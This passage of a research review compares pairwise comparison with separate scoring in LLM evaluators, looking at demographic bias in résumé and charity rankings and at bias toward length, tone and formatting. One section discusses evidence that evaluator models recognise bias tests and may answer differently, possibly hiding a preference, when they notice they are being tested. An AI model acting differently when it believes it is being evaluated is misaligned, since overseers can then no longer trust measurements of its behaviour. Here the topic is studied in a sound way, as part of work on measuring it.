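Random groups, however, contain few similar candidates. Two random profiles would match on experience, reputation, skills, rate and remote work only about once in 450 pairs. Candidates with different strengths can be equally good overall, but the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Under the simple noise model, a bonus of 0.002 points would give women a win rate of about 50.04 percent against otherwise comparable men. Rounding also probably didn't hide a much larger bonus, because the profiles scored from 3 to 9 and many would have been close to a rounding boundary. If names really mattered more in the rankings, Gemini must have judged candidates differently when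 it saw them together.

The increase may also come from the way Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the weights. To compare the two tasks, they turned each effect into a share of the total:

*normalised weight* = size of the effect, ignoring its sign ÷ sum of the sizes of all effects

A bachelor's degree accounts for about 1.1 percent of the total, which includes the small effects omitted from the table above. If the effects of experience and reputation halved and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 1.6 percent, even though the degree's own effect was unchanged. Ignoring the sign also removes the direction of the bias, so a larger weight for women's names could mean that Gemini favoured women or penalised them. When an effect's true value is zero, random error always increases its measured size. If the ranking test used fewer profiles than the scoring test, names would tend to gain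 weight for that reason alone.

A more basic problem is that the appendix prints the same prompt for ranking as for scoring. The prompt describes one profile, asks for a score out of ten, and never mentions an order. This is probably a copying mistake, but it is unclear whether Gemini could declare ties, or whether it ranked the profiles at all rather than scoring three in one request. Hoffmann and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and leave a formal test to later work.

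### Four names on the same résumé

The Texas study, *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation* by Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues, has clearer numbers. The researchers put names from four groups, such as Jake Thompson, Emily Sullivan, Darnell Washington and Shanice Williams, on identical résumés. They tested models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Phi families. The poster is undated but cites an audit from December 2025.

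When the models ranked the four résumés, White women came first 40 percent of the time and Black men came last 34.7 percent of the time. Without a preference, both figures would be 25 percent. On average, Black candidates ranked 0.28 positions worse than White candidates, and men ranked 0.32 positions worse than women. Because each batch had two candidates of each race and two of each gender, these gaps mean that a White candidate ranked above a Black candidate about 57 percent of the time, and a woman ranked above a man about 58 percent of the time. The preference for women is close in size to the one in Rozado's comparisons.

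The separate scores differed by less than one point out of 100, with standardised gaps below 0.02. The poster concludes that independent scoring "eliminates bias", but the same small preference could produce both these gaps and the bias in rankings. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, mostly because some résumés are better than others. A standardised gap of 0.02 is then 0.2 points. When the résumés in a batch are identical, their scores differ only through this preference and noise. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a preference of 0.2 points gives a win rate of 57 percent.

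The significance tests add little. Every *p*-value for the scores was above 0.8, which would happen by chance only 4 percent of the time with just two independent tests. This is probably because the tests treated the groups' scores as unrelated, although they came from the same résumés. Comparing the scores within each résumé would have been much more sensitive.

GPT reversed the usual pattern and favoured Black men over White women. If all four models ran equally often and GPT put White women first at most 25 percent of the time, the other three must have averaged at least 45 percent. The two GPT models in FAIRE also ranked Black résumés first, although they received explicit race labels.

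Bamgbelu and colleagues tried eight styles of prompt, and the order of the groups stayed much the same, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of a single prompt. A "blind evaluation" prompt produced the smallest differences but did not remove them.

Bamgbelu and colleagues appear to have published this work only as a poster, and they do not report the model versions, the number of rankings or whether they rotated the names through the four positions. Rotation matters because an evaluator with no preference between groups might return identical résumés in the order it received them.

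### What a ranking of identical résumés measures

The evaluator in such a test has no good reason to rank anyone first, so a strict ranking can show that names influence an arbitrary decision, but not that the evaluator considers one group better qualified.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) shows how rarely a strict ranking lets a model express equality. The study gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, batches of requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. In some batches, the requests were identical except for names that signalled race. The ranking prompt did not offer ties, and the models broke the required format to give equal ranks in only 6.8 percent of these batches. When the models had $10,000 to divide among the same claimants, the typical model split it equally every time. Grok 4.20 was an exception and split the money equally in only about a third of the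 batches.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their test of job, loan and medical applications, and all five models declared a tie in every batch of identical applications. They left out a version without ties, arguing that position would be the only systematic influence on a forced choice. The Texas results suggest that names can also influence forced choices, unless the order of the résumés caused those results. In Chen and Xiao's forced comparisons, where one résumé had an extra section, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever candidate came first.

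However, models that are allowed to declare a tie don't always do so. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that models did not reliably abstain when candidates were equally qualified.

If names only break ties, their effect should shrink when the candidates differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results are consistent with this. In 750 batches of applications of mixed quality, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. That limit is less than a fifth of the gap reported on the Texas poster. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough.

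Lukk found the opposite. When the requests in a batch also differed in content, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, and more variable payments produce larger gaps by chance. But Lukk also found small differences in estimates that kept the sign and pooled all 14 models. Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White claimants on a five-point scale when the models rated requests separately, but ranked 0.067 positions lower when the models ranked requests together.

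Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether such a reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find one. When they reran Lukk's charity requests on their own five models, both differences went in the same directions as before, but neither was statistically significant. They suspect that something in the charity requests produces the reversal, but their ranking prompt also differed from Lukk's by allowing ties.

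A tie-breaking bias matters most to an employer at the cutoff for a shortlist, where several candidates may be almost equally good. If the evaluator could report a tie, the employer could break it by lottery, so the candidates' names wouldn't decide it.

### Whether the evaluator recognises the test

A batch of four copies of one résumé under four names looks like a bias test, and a model that recognises the test may answer differently. Neither Hoffmann and colleagues nor Bamgbelu and colleagues measured this, but the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested described 89 percent of such batches as bias tests when asked an open question afterwards.

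In a multiple-choice version of the question, the figure rose to 100 percent. But the models also chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of disguised batches that contained no contrast between racial groups or genders, compared with 5 percent when they answered in their own words. Offering the option seems to have encouraged the models to choose it. Even the open answers show only what a model can work out when asked, not whether it considered the question while ranking.

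Other work also shows how much the measurement depends on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that questions that detected test awareness well in one model could do little better than chance on another.

Lukk suggests that the models may have paid claimants equally because they recognised a test, since they rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical claimants needed help for different reasons. However, unlike a name, losing a job through drinking might seem relevant to a donor. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a more informative control, in which their models also tied every batch where the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models may simply have given equal candidates equal ranks, but they also described most of those batches as bias tests, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

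The evidence that signs of a test can change answers is stronger for other tasks. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronouns they associated with physical traits. Prompts that mentioned gender or resembled test questions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. But a prompt that asks for a "gendered pronoun" also changes the task, so some of the shift may not come from recognising a test.

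In a more direct experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias. That bias came from the models' own values rather than a preference between demographic groups, so the result may not apply to hiring.

If recognising a bias test has the same effect in résumé rankings, it should make them look fairer, so it would not explain well why the Texas rankings showed more bias than the scores. A model that recognised the test might also overcorrect and put a disadvantaged group first. That would fit GPT's preference for Black men, but no one has tested it. Malt's random groups were probably much harder to recognise as a test, because the candidates differed in many ways besides their names.

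## Two studies in which scoring showed as much bias as comparison

Scoring candidates separately does not always make an evaluator look fairer. In 2026, researchers in Singapore found that the gap between demographic groups was about the same size whether models scored résumés one at a time or compared them in pairs. In 2025, in MALIBU, Mirza and colleagues found significant differences between groups in separate scores, while one of their two models made fairly balanced choices in comparisons.

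### Forty-one versions of the same résumé

The Singapore team collected 100 job descriptions from 20 occupations, including nurse, civil engineer and paralegal. For each description, a language model wrote a résumé with no hint of the candidate's ethnicity or gender. The team told the model to include weaknesses, such as too little experience, so that scores would not bunch at the top of the scale.

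The researchers then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested the candidate's ethnicity and gender, with five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women). One Chinese male version lists Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer work repairing electronics, and building computers as a hobby. One Indian female version lists Tamil, classical dance, teaching dance to girls, and sewing traditional outfits. When 32 professionals reviewed a sample of the résumés, they nearly always recognised the intended ethnicity once they had seen all four kinds of clue.

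The researchers used the resulting 100 neutral résumés and 4,000 marked ones to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In the comparison test, the model was given the job description, a marked résumé and its unmarked original, and had to choose the stronger candidate or call a tie. Each pair was tested in both orders. If the added details are irrelevant to the job, each group should have a win rate of 50 percent against the originals.

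In the scoring test, the model read one résumé at a time and rated how well it matched the job from 1 to 100. For each job, the researchers checked which of the 41 versions had the highest score. A group's top-score rate is how often it reaches that score. Ideally, all 41 versions would tie, giving every group a rate of 100 percent.

The researchers calculated two measures for each test. The first is the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The second is the distance between the average rate and the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

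| Average over 18 models | Comparison with the original | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Gap between groups, with a rationale | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Distance from the ideal | 0.201 | 0.702 |
| Distance from the ideal, with a rationale | 0.222 | 0.759 |

### Why the distance from the ideal is misleading

Scoring appears to be more than three times as far from its ideal as comparison is, but scoring's ideal is harder to reach. If a model gives 40 versions of a résumé 68 points and one version 69, the average is almost the same as if all 41 had received 68, yet 40 of them miss the top score.

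Even an unbiased evaluator could do badly on this measure. If an evaluator gave every version the same score, but each version had a 3 percent chance of receiving an extra point at random, all 41 versions would tie in only about 29 percent of jobs. Any given version would reach the top score about 32 percent of the time, which is 0.68 from the ideal and close to the 0.70 the researchers measured. In pairwise comparisons, the same random points would help the marked résumé as often as the original, so the marked résumé's win rate would stay at 50 percent.

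The distance in the comparison test does not measure bias between groups either. The marked versions won about 60 percent of comparisons overall. That is 10 points above parity out of a possible 50, which matches the reported 0.20. Much of that advantage may come just from having an extra section, as it seemed to in Chen and Xiao's test.

A model can also be far from the ideal and still treat the groups fairly evenly. Qwen3-8B gave the top score to only 11 percent of the versions it scored, while Mistral Small 3.2 gave it to 67 percent. But the gap between groups was smaller for Qwen, at 3.6 percentage points, than for Mistral, at 8.5.

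The instruction to "use the full range and be precise" might have caused small, artificial differences in scores. The researchers checked this with four smaller models by removing the instruction, and then by replacing it with one to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between groups hardly changed. It was 0.067 with the original instruction, 0.064 without it and 0.061 with the replacement.

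The gap is therefore the better measure for comparing the two methods, though it does not put them on a common scale. A six-point difference in win rates is not the same as a six-point difference in the chance of beating or tying with 40 other versions. The underlying scores differed very little. Without a rationale, no group's average was more than 2.3 percent from the model's overall average, or about 1.6 points for a model that averages 68. A test based on average scores would have made these models look much fairer.

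### The groups that gained and lost

Chinese men did best under both methods. Their average rank among the eight groups was 1.32 under comparison and 2.25 under scoring. Indian candidates did worst under comparison, while Malay women did worst under scoring.

The gender gap was clearer in the scoring test, where men placed above women in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places. In the comparison test, men did better among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women did better among Indian and Malay candidates. An employer's conclusion about which applicants needed protection could depend on which test it ran.

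Models also agreed with each other more when comparing than when scoring. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (all models put the groups in the same order), was 0.73 for comparison and 0.48 for scoring. Top-score rates may vary more between models because they depend so heavily on single points.

Unlike these studies, Rozado (and, separately, Hoffstedde and colleagues) found a preference for women. Their main tests used names to signal gender, whereas the Singapore résumés mostly used activities and hobbies, which may also reflect a person's skills. An employer might reasonably value robotics club membership for an engineering job. In the comparison test, 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men highest for jobs with a gender-balanced workforce, but only four did so for jobs held mostly by women. The models may have been matching hobbies to jobs, stereotyping the jobs by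 gender, or both.

The evidence for an ethnic preference is stronger. In a further test, the researchers kept only the line listing languages and used only jobs that did not ask for a particular language. All four models in this test chose the version with the Chinese-associated language most often. The gap between the highest and lowest win rates ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers ran this test only with comparisons, so it does not show whether language alone would shift the scores.

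Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias. When models had to write two or three sentences before answering, the average gap between groups rose slightly under both methods. The gap grew for nine of the 18 models under comparison and for ten under scoring, and shrank for the rest. Neither split is statistically significant.

### A comparison that never showed two groups

Each comparison in the Singapore study paired a marked résumé with its unmarked original, so the model never had to choose between candidates from two groups, such as Chinese and Malay. The study therefore tests whether comparing résumés changes the bias, but not whether a visible contrast between groups does.

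This may be why its two methods gave such similar gaps. If models judge differently only when they see two groups together, neither method would have triggered that shift in judgment. But the cues, models and measures also differ from those in earlier studies, so the similarity is weak evidence for this explanation.

For jobs with a balanced workforce, résumés with Chinese markers won 64.8 percent of comparisons against the originals, and those with Indian markers won 58.0 percent. The simple noise model therefore predicts that a résumé with Chinese markers would beat one with Indian markers about 57 percent of the time. If a direct comparison gave a very different result, that would suggest that seeing the two groups together had changed the LLM's judgement.

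### Answers labelled by their author's identity

MALIBU does put two groups in the same prompt. Mirza and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write two answers to each task, such as guiding a client through a fitness programme, and then attached a label to each answer, such as "a female wrote this". The labels covered two genders, four racial or ethnic groups, and Muslim, Jewish, Christian and atheist identities.

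The evaluator was a group of model agents, separate instances of a model, each with its own persona. The agents discussed the answers by exchanging messages before reaching a consensus. Mirza and colleagues ran the main tests with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, both of which now have successors.

In the first test, the agents scored one labelled answer from 0 to 10 on creativity, accuracy, efficiency and reliability. The answer was always the same, and only its label changed. In the second test, they saw that answer and another, each with a different label, scored both and chose the better one.

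When scoring answers separately, both models gave higher scores on all four criteria to those labelled as written by women. They also tended to score answers with Black and Hispanic labels well on accuracy and reliability. GPT-4o mini gave answers with atheist labels lower scores for accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 gave them the lowest scores overall but the highest for creativity. The differences by gender and race were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not show that the differences were large.

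In the direct comparisons, every group's win rate with GPT-4o mini was within 6.25 points of the mean, which Mirza and colleagues describe as relatively balanced. DeepSeek-V3 showed stronger preferences in every category, with a significant gap between Christians, who did best among the religious groups, and atheists, who did worst.

The contrast between GPT-4o mini's scores and choices may be smaller than it appears. Gender produced the largest imbalance in its choices, so the favoured gender could have won up to 56.25 percent of comparisons. Rozado reported a similar figure, 56.9 percent, as a consistent bias towards women. Under the simple noise model, a 56.25 percent win rate corresponds to a standardised gap of 0.22. A preference of that size in the separate scores would also be highly statistically significant with enough data. MALIBU's results therefore do not establish that GPT-4o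 mini was more biased when it scored answers separately.

In an earlier version of the scoring test, which included more models, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave women higher scores for creativity but men higher scores for efficiency and quality, while GPT-4o mini gave women higher scores for all three. Mirza and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have gone too far. The scores would fit that explanation, but the researchers did not test how the models' training had changed.

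### Labels and discussion

If GPT-4o mini really was more even-handed in comparisons, several features of the experiment might explain it. One is its use of explicit labels, since a plain statement about the author is harder to miss than a name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, when a label attributed it to themselves rather than to another source. Who had actually produced the work made almost no difference.

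Not every label has such an effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research papers attributed to high-prestige authors, low-prestige authors or no named author. Qwen2.5-VL's average scores stayed between 7.38 and 7.44, and Pixtral-Large's between 7.08 and 7.13. Neither experiment used demographic labels, so they show only that a label's effect depends on its content and on the task.

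LLM evaluators can favor women in separate scores even without an explicit label. Hoffstedde and colleagues found this preference in DeepSeek-V3, one of MALIBU's two models, when only the names on Japanese résumés indicated gender. The paired effect size was 0.15.

MALIBU used the same kind of label in both tests. The labels could have raised the women's scores, but they could explain the more balanced choices only if a label had a different effect when a second one appeared beside it.

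Both tests also involved discussion between agents. Mirza and colleagues report no control with a single judge, so the effect of discussion is unknown. If the agents had simply voted, a small preference should have grown. For example, if three agents judged independently and each chose the woman 54 percent of the time, the majority would choose her 56 percent of the time. But the agents in MALIBU exchanged arguments, which could have strengthened a shared preference or led them to notice and reject it.

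Results from other studies of multi-agent systems are mixed. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that groups of agents were generally less robust to stereotypes than single agents, but that cooperation and debate could limit the amplification of bias. Debate may also add other errors. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested debates between AI judges and reported that GPT-4o mini had the largest drop in consistency on the paper's measure of position bias. Neither result shows whether discussion would affect comparison more than scoring.

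### One answer in scoring, two in comparison

A simpler explanation is that the two answers the agents compared were worded slightly differently, whereas they scored only one answer under different labels. Mirza and colleagues call the two answers "identical in content" in one passage but acknowledge minor differences in phrasing in another.

A consistent preference can barely affect the win rate when the candidates differ in quality, as in the worked example with the payroll clerks. Suppose the wording decided seven out of every eight comparisons, with each label attached to the better answer equally often, and the label decided the eighth, always in favour of women. Women would then win 56.25 percent of comparisons, which is exactly GPT-4o mini's limit.

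This depends on how Mirza and colleagues assigned the labels. They do not say whether they swapped the two answers' labels or changed their order. Without both steps, differences in wording or position could have hidden a preference or created one. They could have tested this explanation by presenting the same answer twice under different labels and allowing a tie.

### Whether a visible contrast prompts correction

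The last explanation is that models correct for bias when the prompt shows a contrast between groups. If a prompt labels one answer as by "a female" and another as by "a male", unequal treatment is easy to recognise, and training may have taught the model to avoid it. A prompt with one labelled answer has no such contrast, so a preference could remain in the score. Bai and colleagues argue nearly the reverse, that relative decisions bring out hidden bias.

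Mirza and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, and their idea of overcorrection is different. It concerns models that favour women even when scoring one answer, whereas correction in a comparison would make the choices more equal.

Lukk found equal payments when claimants differed only in name, which offers some support. When the requests also described different circumstances, the typical model divided the money equally in only 2 percent of the batches that tested for racial bias and 28 percent of those that tested for gender bias. But an unbiased model would also stop dividing the money equally if some claimants seemed to need it more, so the drop alone is not evidence that the model had been suppressing a bias.

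Lukk gives three possible reasons for the equal shares. The models may have detected a test. They may have responded to the prompt's resemblance to bias tests in their training data, without recognising its purpose. Or they may have followed the principle that equal claims deserve equal treatment. His experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons. Only the first two would involve hiding a preference that appears elsewhere.

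Gao and Kreiss provide indirect evidence for the second possibility. They reworded prompts from two published tests of gender bias to make gender more prominent, and the measured bias changed significantly and sometimes reversed. They argue that models could have learned this behavior from patterns in their training data, without any awareness of being tested. Their experiments concerned language about gender, though, not choices between labelled candidates.

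The hypothesis does not easily explain the results of FAIRE, which tested one of the same models, GPT-4o-mini. The model's rankings were far from even, although the race labels made the contrast about as visible as possible.

Rozado and the Texas A&M team both found stronger preferences when candidates appeared together. If a visible contrast between candidates prompts evaluators to correct for bias, it must do so only in some models or tasks, or only when they may declare a tie.

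The hypothesis also predicts that a preference will reappear when researchers disguise the contrast. In Lukk's experiment, the average gap in payments between men and women rose from $25 to $102 when the requests had different content, though some of that rise, like the one for race, may be due to chance. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no sizeable penalty for Black names in their disguised hiring batches.

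A direct test would have one judge score the same answer under two labels in separate prompts, then compare the two labelled copies side by side, with ties allowed. The judge would also compare them in a mix with other answers of varying quality, with the labels rotated among the answers. If correction explains MALIBU's results, the preference should appear in the separate scores, disappear in the side-by-side comparison and return in the mixed one.

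## Bias towards length, tone and style in evaluators of written answers

MALIBU changed the stated author of an answer and left the text almost untouched, while other studies leave the author out and change how the answer reads. Two of these found that length, polish and a confident tone sway LLM evaluators more when they compare answers than when they score each one alone. Comparison also tends to agree better with human judgement. These findings are compatible, but neither applies directly to names on résumés.

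### Answers that look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, used 319 pairs of answers from a test set called LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the user's instruction, while the other looks more impressive but doesn't. One instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its path. The second lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis, automated trading and more. The human label favours the first answer because the instruction called for a single example. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list for its breadth.

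Five models, all since replaced, judged the pairs by both methods. For separate scoring, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, which makes ties rare. The table shows how often each model favoured the answer that followed the instruction, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Model | Separate scores | Comparison | Comparison with PRePair |
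|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

Every model did worse when comparing answers than when scoring them separately, but the gap was much smaller for the strongest model, GPT-4o, at 1.9 points, or six pairs out of 319. GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse than chance when it compared answers, so their style must have misled it. Scoring them separately only brought it back to about chance, which means it no longer favoured the impressive answer but still couldn't identify the correct one. Llama's gap is less certain, because a longer version of the paper by Jeong and colleagues also gives 61.4 percent as its accuracy under comparison.

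### Describing a flaw and choosing the answer anyway

Jeong and colleagues then had an evaluator, apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo, list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing one. Two of the researchers read 100 explanations that had ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the evaluator had accurately described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. For example, when it compared two headlines about the benefits of spinach, it wrote that "Spinach It To Win" might seem exaggerated, then picked that headline.

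This suggests that the evaluator could detect the flaw but gave it too little weight. However, the prompt required weaknesses for both answers, even the good one, so naming a real flaw doesn't show that the evaluator could assess how much it mattered.

PRePair, the proposed remedy, splits the task into three requests. In the first two, the evaluator analyses each answer without seeing the other. In the third, it receives both answers and both analyses, then chooses between the answers. Given the two answers about artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo's output now noted that the long list did not meet the request for one example, and the model chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

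Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improved accuracy by an average of 24.48 percent across six models. This figure is an average of relative gains. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and most of that rise came from the weaker models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o still did slightly better with plain separate scores than with PRePair.

In a control version, the evaluator also analysed each answer, but with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 37.6 percent in this version, compared with 54.2 percent when it analysed each answer alone, while GPT-4o did equally well in both. On ordinary pairs, where neither answer was meant to mislead, PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points compared with simply asking them to choose the better answer.

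### Rewriting an answer in a different tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) changed the style of answers by adding distractors, their term for irrelevant but appealing features. The three distractors were an assertive tone, elaborate wording and flattery. The evaluators were two Llama and two Qwen models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

In one experiment, LLM evaluators judged only whether answers obeyed formatting rules, such as using bullet points or avoiding the word "yes". Software had confirmed that both answers in each pair obeyed every rule. When the evaluators scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

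The main experiment used conversations from MT-Bench, a common test set for chatbots. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers an evaluator preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to add a distractor, such as an assertive tone, and repeated the comparison. In one conversation, the user describes passengers getting on and off a bus and asks how many boarded at the terminal. The original answer is 15. The assertive version states that it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded. The correct number is 38, but the rewriting prompt forbade corrections.

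| Distractor | Verdicts that flipped, separate scores | Verdicts that flipped, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Elaborate wording | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattery | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Tripathi and colleagues also rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in an assertive tone. The chatbots rose in a ranking built from comparisons and moved less in one built from scores. The researchers recommend scoring answers separately for tasks such as checking whether they are correct or follow instructions. They think forcing a choice is unsuitable for answers of similar quality because it exaggerates small differences.

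The flip rates probably overstate the effect of tone. All three distractors flipped almost the same share of verdicts, even though flattery and elaborate wording are very different. Something common to every rewrite, such as o3-mini's more polished prose, may explain much of the result. Noise would also contribute, because the test always starts from the losing answer and counts only changes in its favour. A neutral rewrite, like the one Yang and colleagues used for medical questions, would have shown how many verdicts flip without any distractor.

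An evaluator can also have a low flip rate because it is insensitive, since one that gave every answer a 5 would never flip. But another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that insensitivity is not the whole explanation. They paired an answer that followed three formatting rules with one that broke some of them, then made the second answer more assertive. Separate scores still ranked the first answer higher about as often as before, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the second answer broke only one or two rules.

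### Why comparison often agrees better with people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *UDA*, an AAAI conference paper about correcting biased judges, writing that comparison consistently outperforms separate scoring. They cite results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known preference, where GPT-4o was 90.5 percent accurate with comparison and 88.0 percent accurate with separate scores. Smaller models, however, tended to be more accurate with separate scores.

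Both figures come from the March 2025 study by Wang and colleagues. They apply to one setting, in which GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning and the researchers averaged over the probabilities of its possible answers. The results by category are more revealing than the totals:

| RewardBench category | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Chat Hard | 79.8% | 79.4% |
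| Safety | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| Reasoning | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| All | 88.0% | 90.5% |

Comparison has no advantage over direct scoring in Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar's misleading pairs. The *UDA* citation is accurate, but the general claim it supports is based on a lead that disappears when style and quality conflict.

The figures for smaller models also depend on whether the model reasons first. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3 percent of the time with separate scores and 68.6 percent with comparison. Reasoning first lowered its accuracy with separate scores to 72.7 percent and raised its accuracy with comparison to 74.2 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that an evaluator needs to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer.

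Pairwise comparison does better than separate scoring partly because separate scores can tie. Landesberg found that GPT-5 chose the better of two chatbot answers 80.6 percent of the time in comparisons and 60.5 percent with separate scores, counting a tie as half right. Without ties, the figures were 81.1 and 75.2 percent. *PersEvalBench* (October 2026), a study of how well answers use a person's history, shows the effect more clearly. Separate scores from 1 to 5 put the right answer first in 63.0 percent of pairs, tied in 35.9 percent, and put the wrong answer first in only about 1 percent. Comparison was right 89.0 percent of the time, but it also seems to have put the wrong answer first much more often than separate scoring did.

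Other results from 2026 are less uniform. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested predictions of people's emotional responses to news. Comparisons pooled from five models agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 points more often than separate scores did. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods. Many of its models gave every reply the same score, so their scores could not rank the replies. Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores, and on coherence they agreed with people better than its comparisons did.

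There is also an argument that separate scoring is the more vulnerable method. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which deals with models that favour their own writing, describes a halo effect, in which an evaluator that recognises a familiar style may raise its scores on every criterion, including accuracy and clarity. It proposes showing two answers together and requiring a choice on each criterion, which is almost the reverse of PRePair. However, this adds a comparison as well as separating the criteria, and asking about each criterion separately might reduce the halo on its own.

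### How a more accurate method can be easier to mislead

Comparison can make an evaluator better at noticing differences of every kind, including irrelevant ones. Suppose an evaluator adds an answer's lead in quality to a fraction of its lead in style, plus some noise. In separate scoring, the fraction is 0.2 and the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1. In comparison, the fraction rises to 0.6 but the noise falls to 0.5. With these invented numbers, the evaluator would pick the better answer this often:

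| Pair | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer leads by 1 in quality, equal in style | 84% | 98% |
| Better answer leads by 1 in quality, trails by 2 in style | 73% | 34% |

Comparison would be more accurate overall if fewer than about a quarter of the pairs were of the second kind. It would therefore be more accurate than scoring on a test set of ordinary answers, but less accurate on one like LLMBar.

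Lower noise can make an evaluator pick the worse answer more often when style outweighs quality, even if the evaluator gives style the same weight under both methods. With a style weight of 0.6 for both, separate scoring would pick the better answer in the second row 42 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for comparison.

Style may gain weight in a comparison because evaluators simplify a complex choice by concentrating on superficial features, as people did in research cited by Jeong and colleagues. Another possible explanation is Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, which holds that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. A reader can often tell that an answer ignores an instruction without seeing a second answer, but it is harder to tell whether an answer is unusually detailed. A longer answer beside it makes the difference obvious, much as a dictionary with 20,000 entries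 made it easier to judge one with 10,000.

People sometimes show the opposite pattern. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) reports that human raters gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accuracy when comparing answers. The same hypothesis could explain this, because an error may be hard to notice until another answer contradicts it.

### Newer judges and longer answers

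The evidence on whether newer models still favour long answers is contradictory. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare answers from MT-Bench in March and April 2026. For every model, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They warn that they used a single prompt and switched off the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

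Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a strong preference for length in two of the same models. The test used answers expanded to about 2.8 times their original length, and the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. Their correlations in Norman and colleagues' test were 0.001 and 0.003. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter answers. *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026) also reported that Llama 3.3 70B favoured longer answers 9.9 points more than people did.

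One likely reason for the contradiction is that Norman and colleagues' pairs differed in quality, which can hide a preference, as it did for the payroll clerks' résumés. All 21 of their correlations are also surprisingly small, between 0.0004 and 0.0103. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would usually move a correlation by 0.015 to 0.02, so the measure may not have captured the bias properly.

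Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. Four of the five models strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the markdown answer 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time, and the fifth model, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent of the time.

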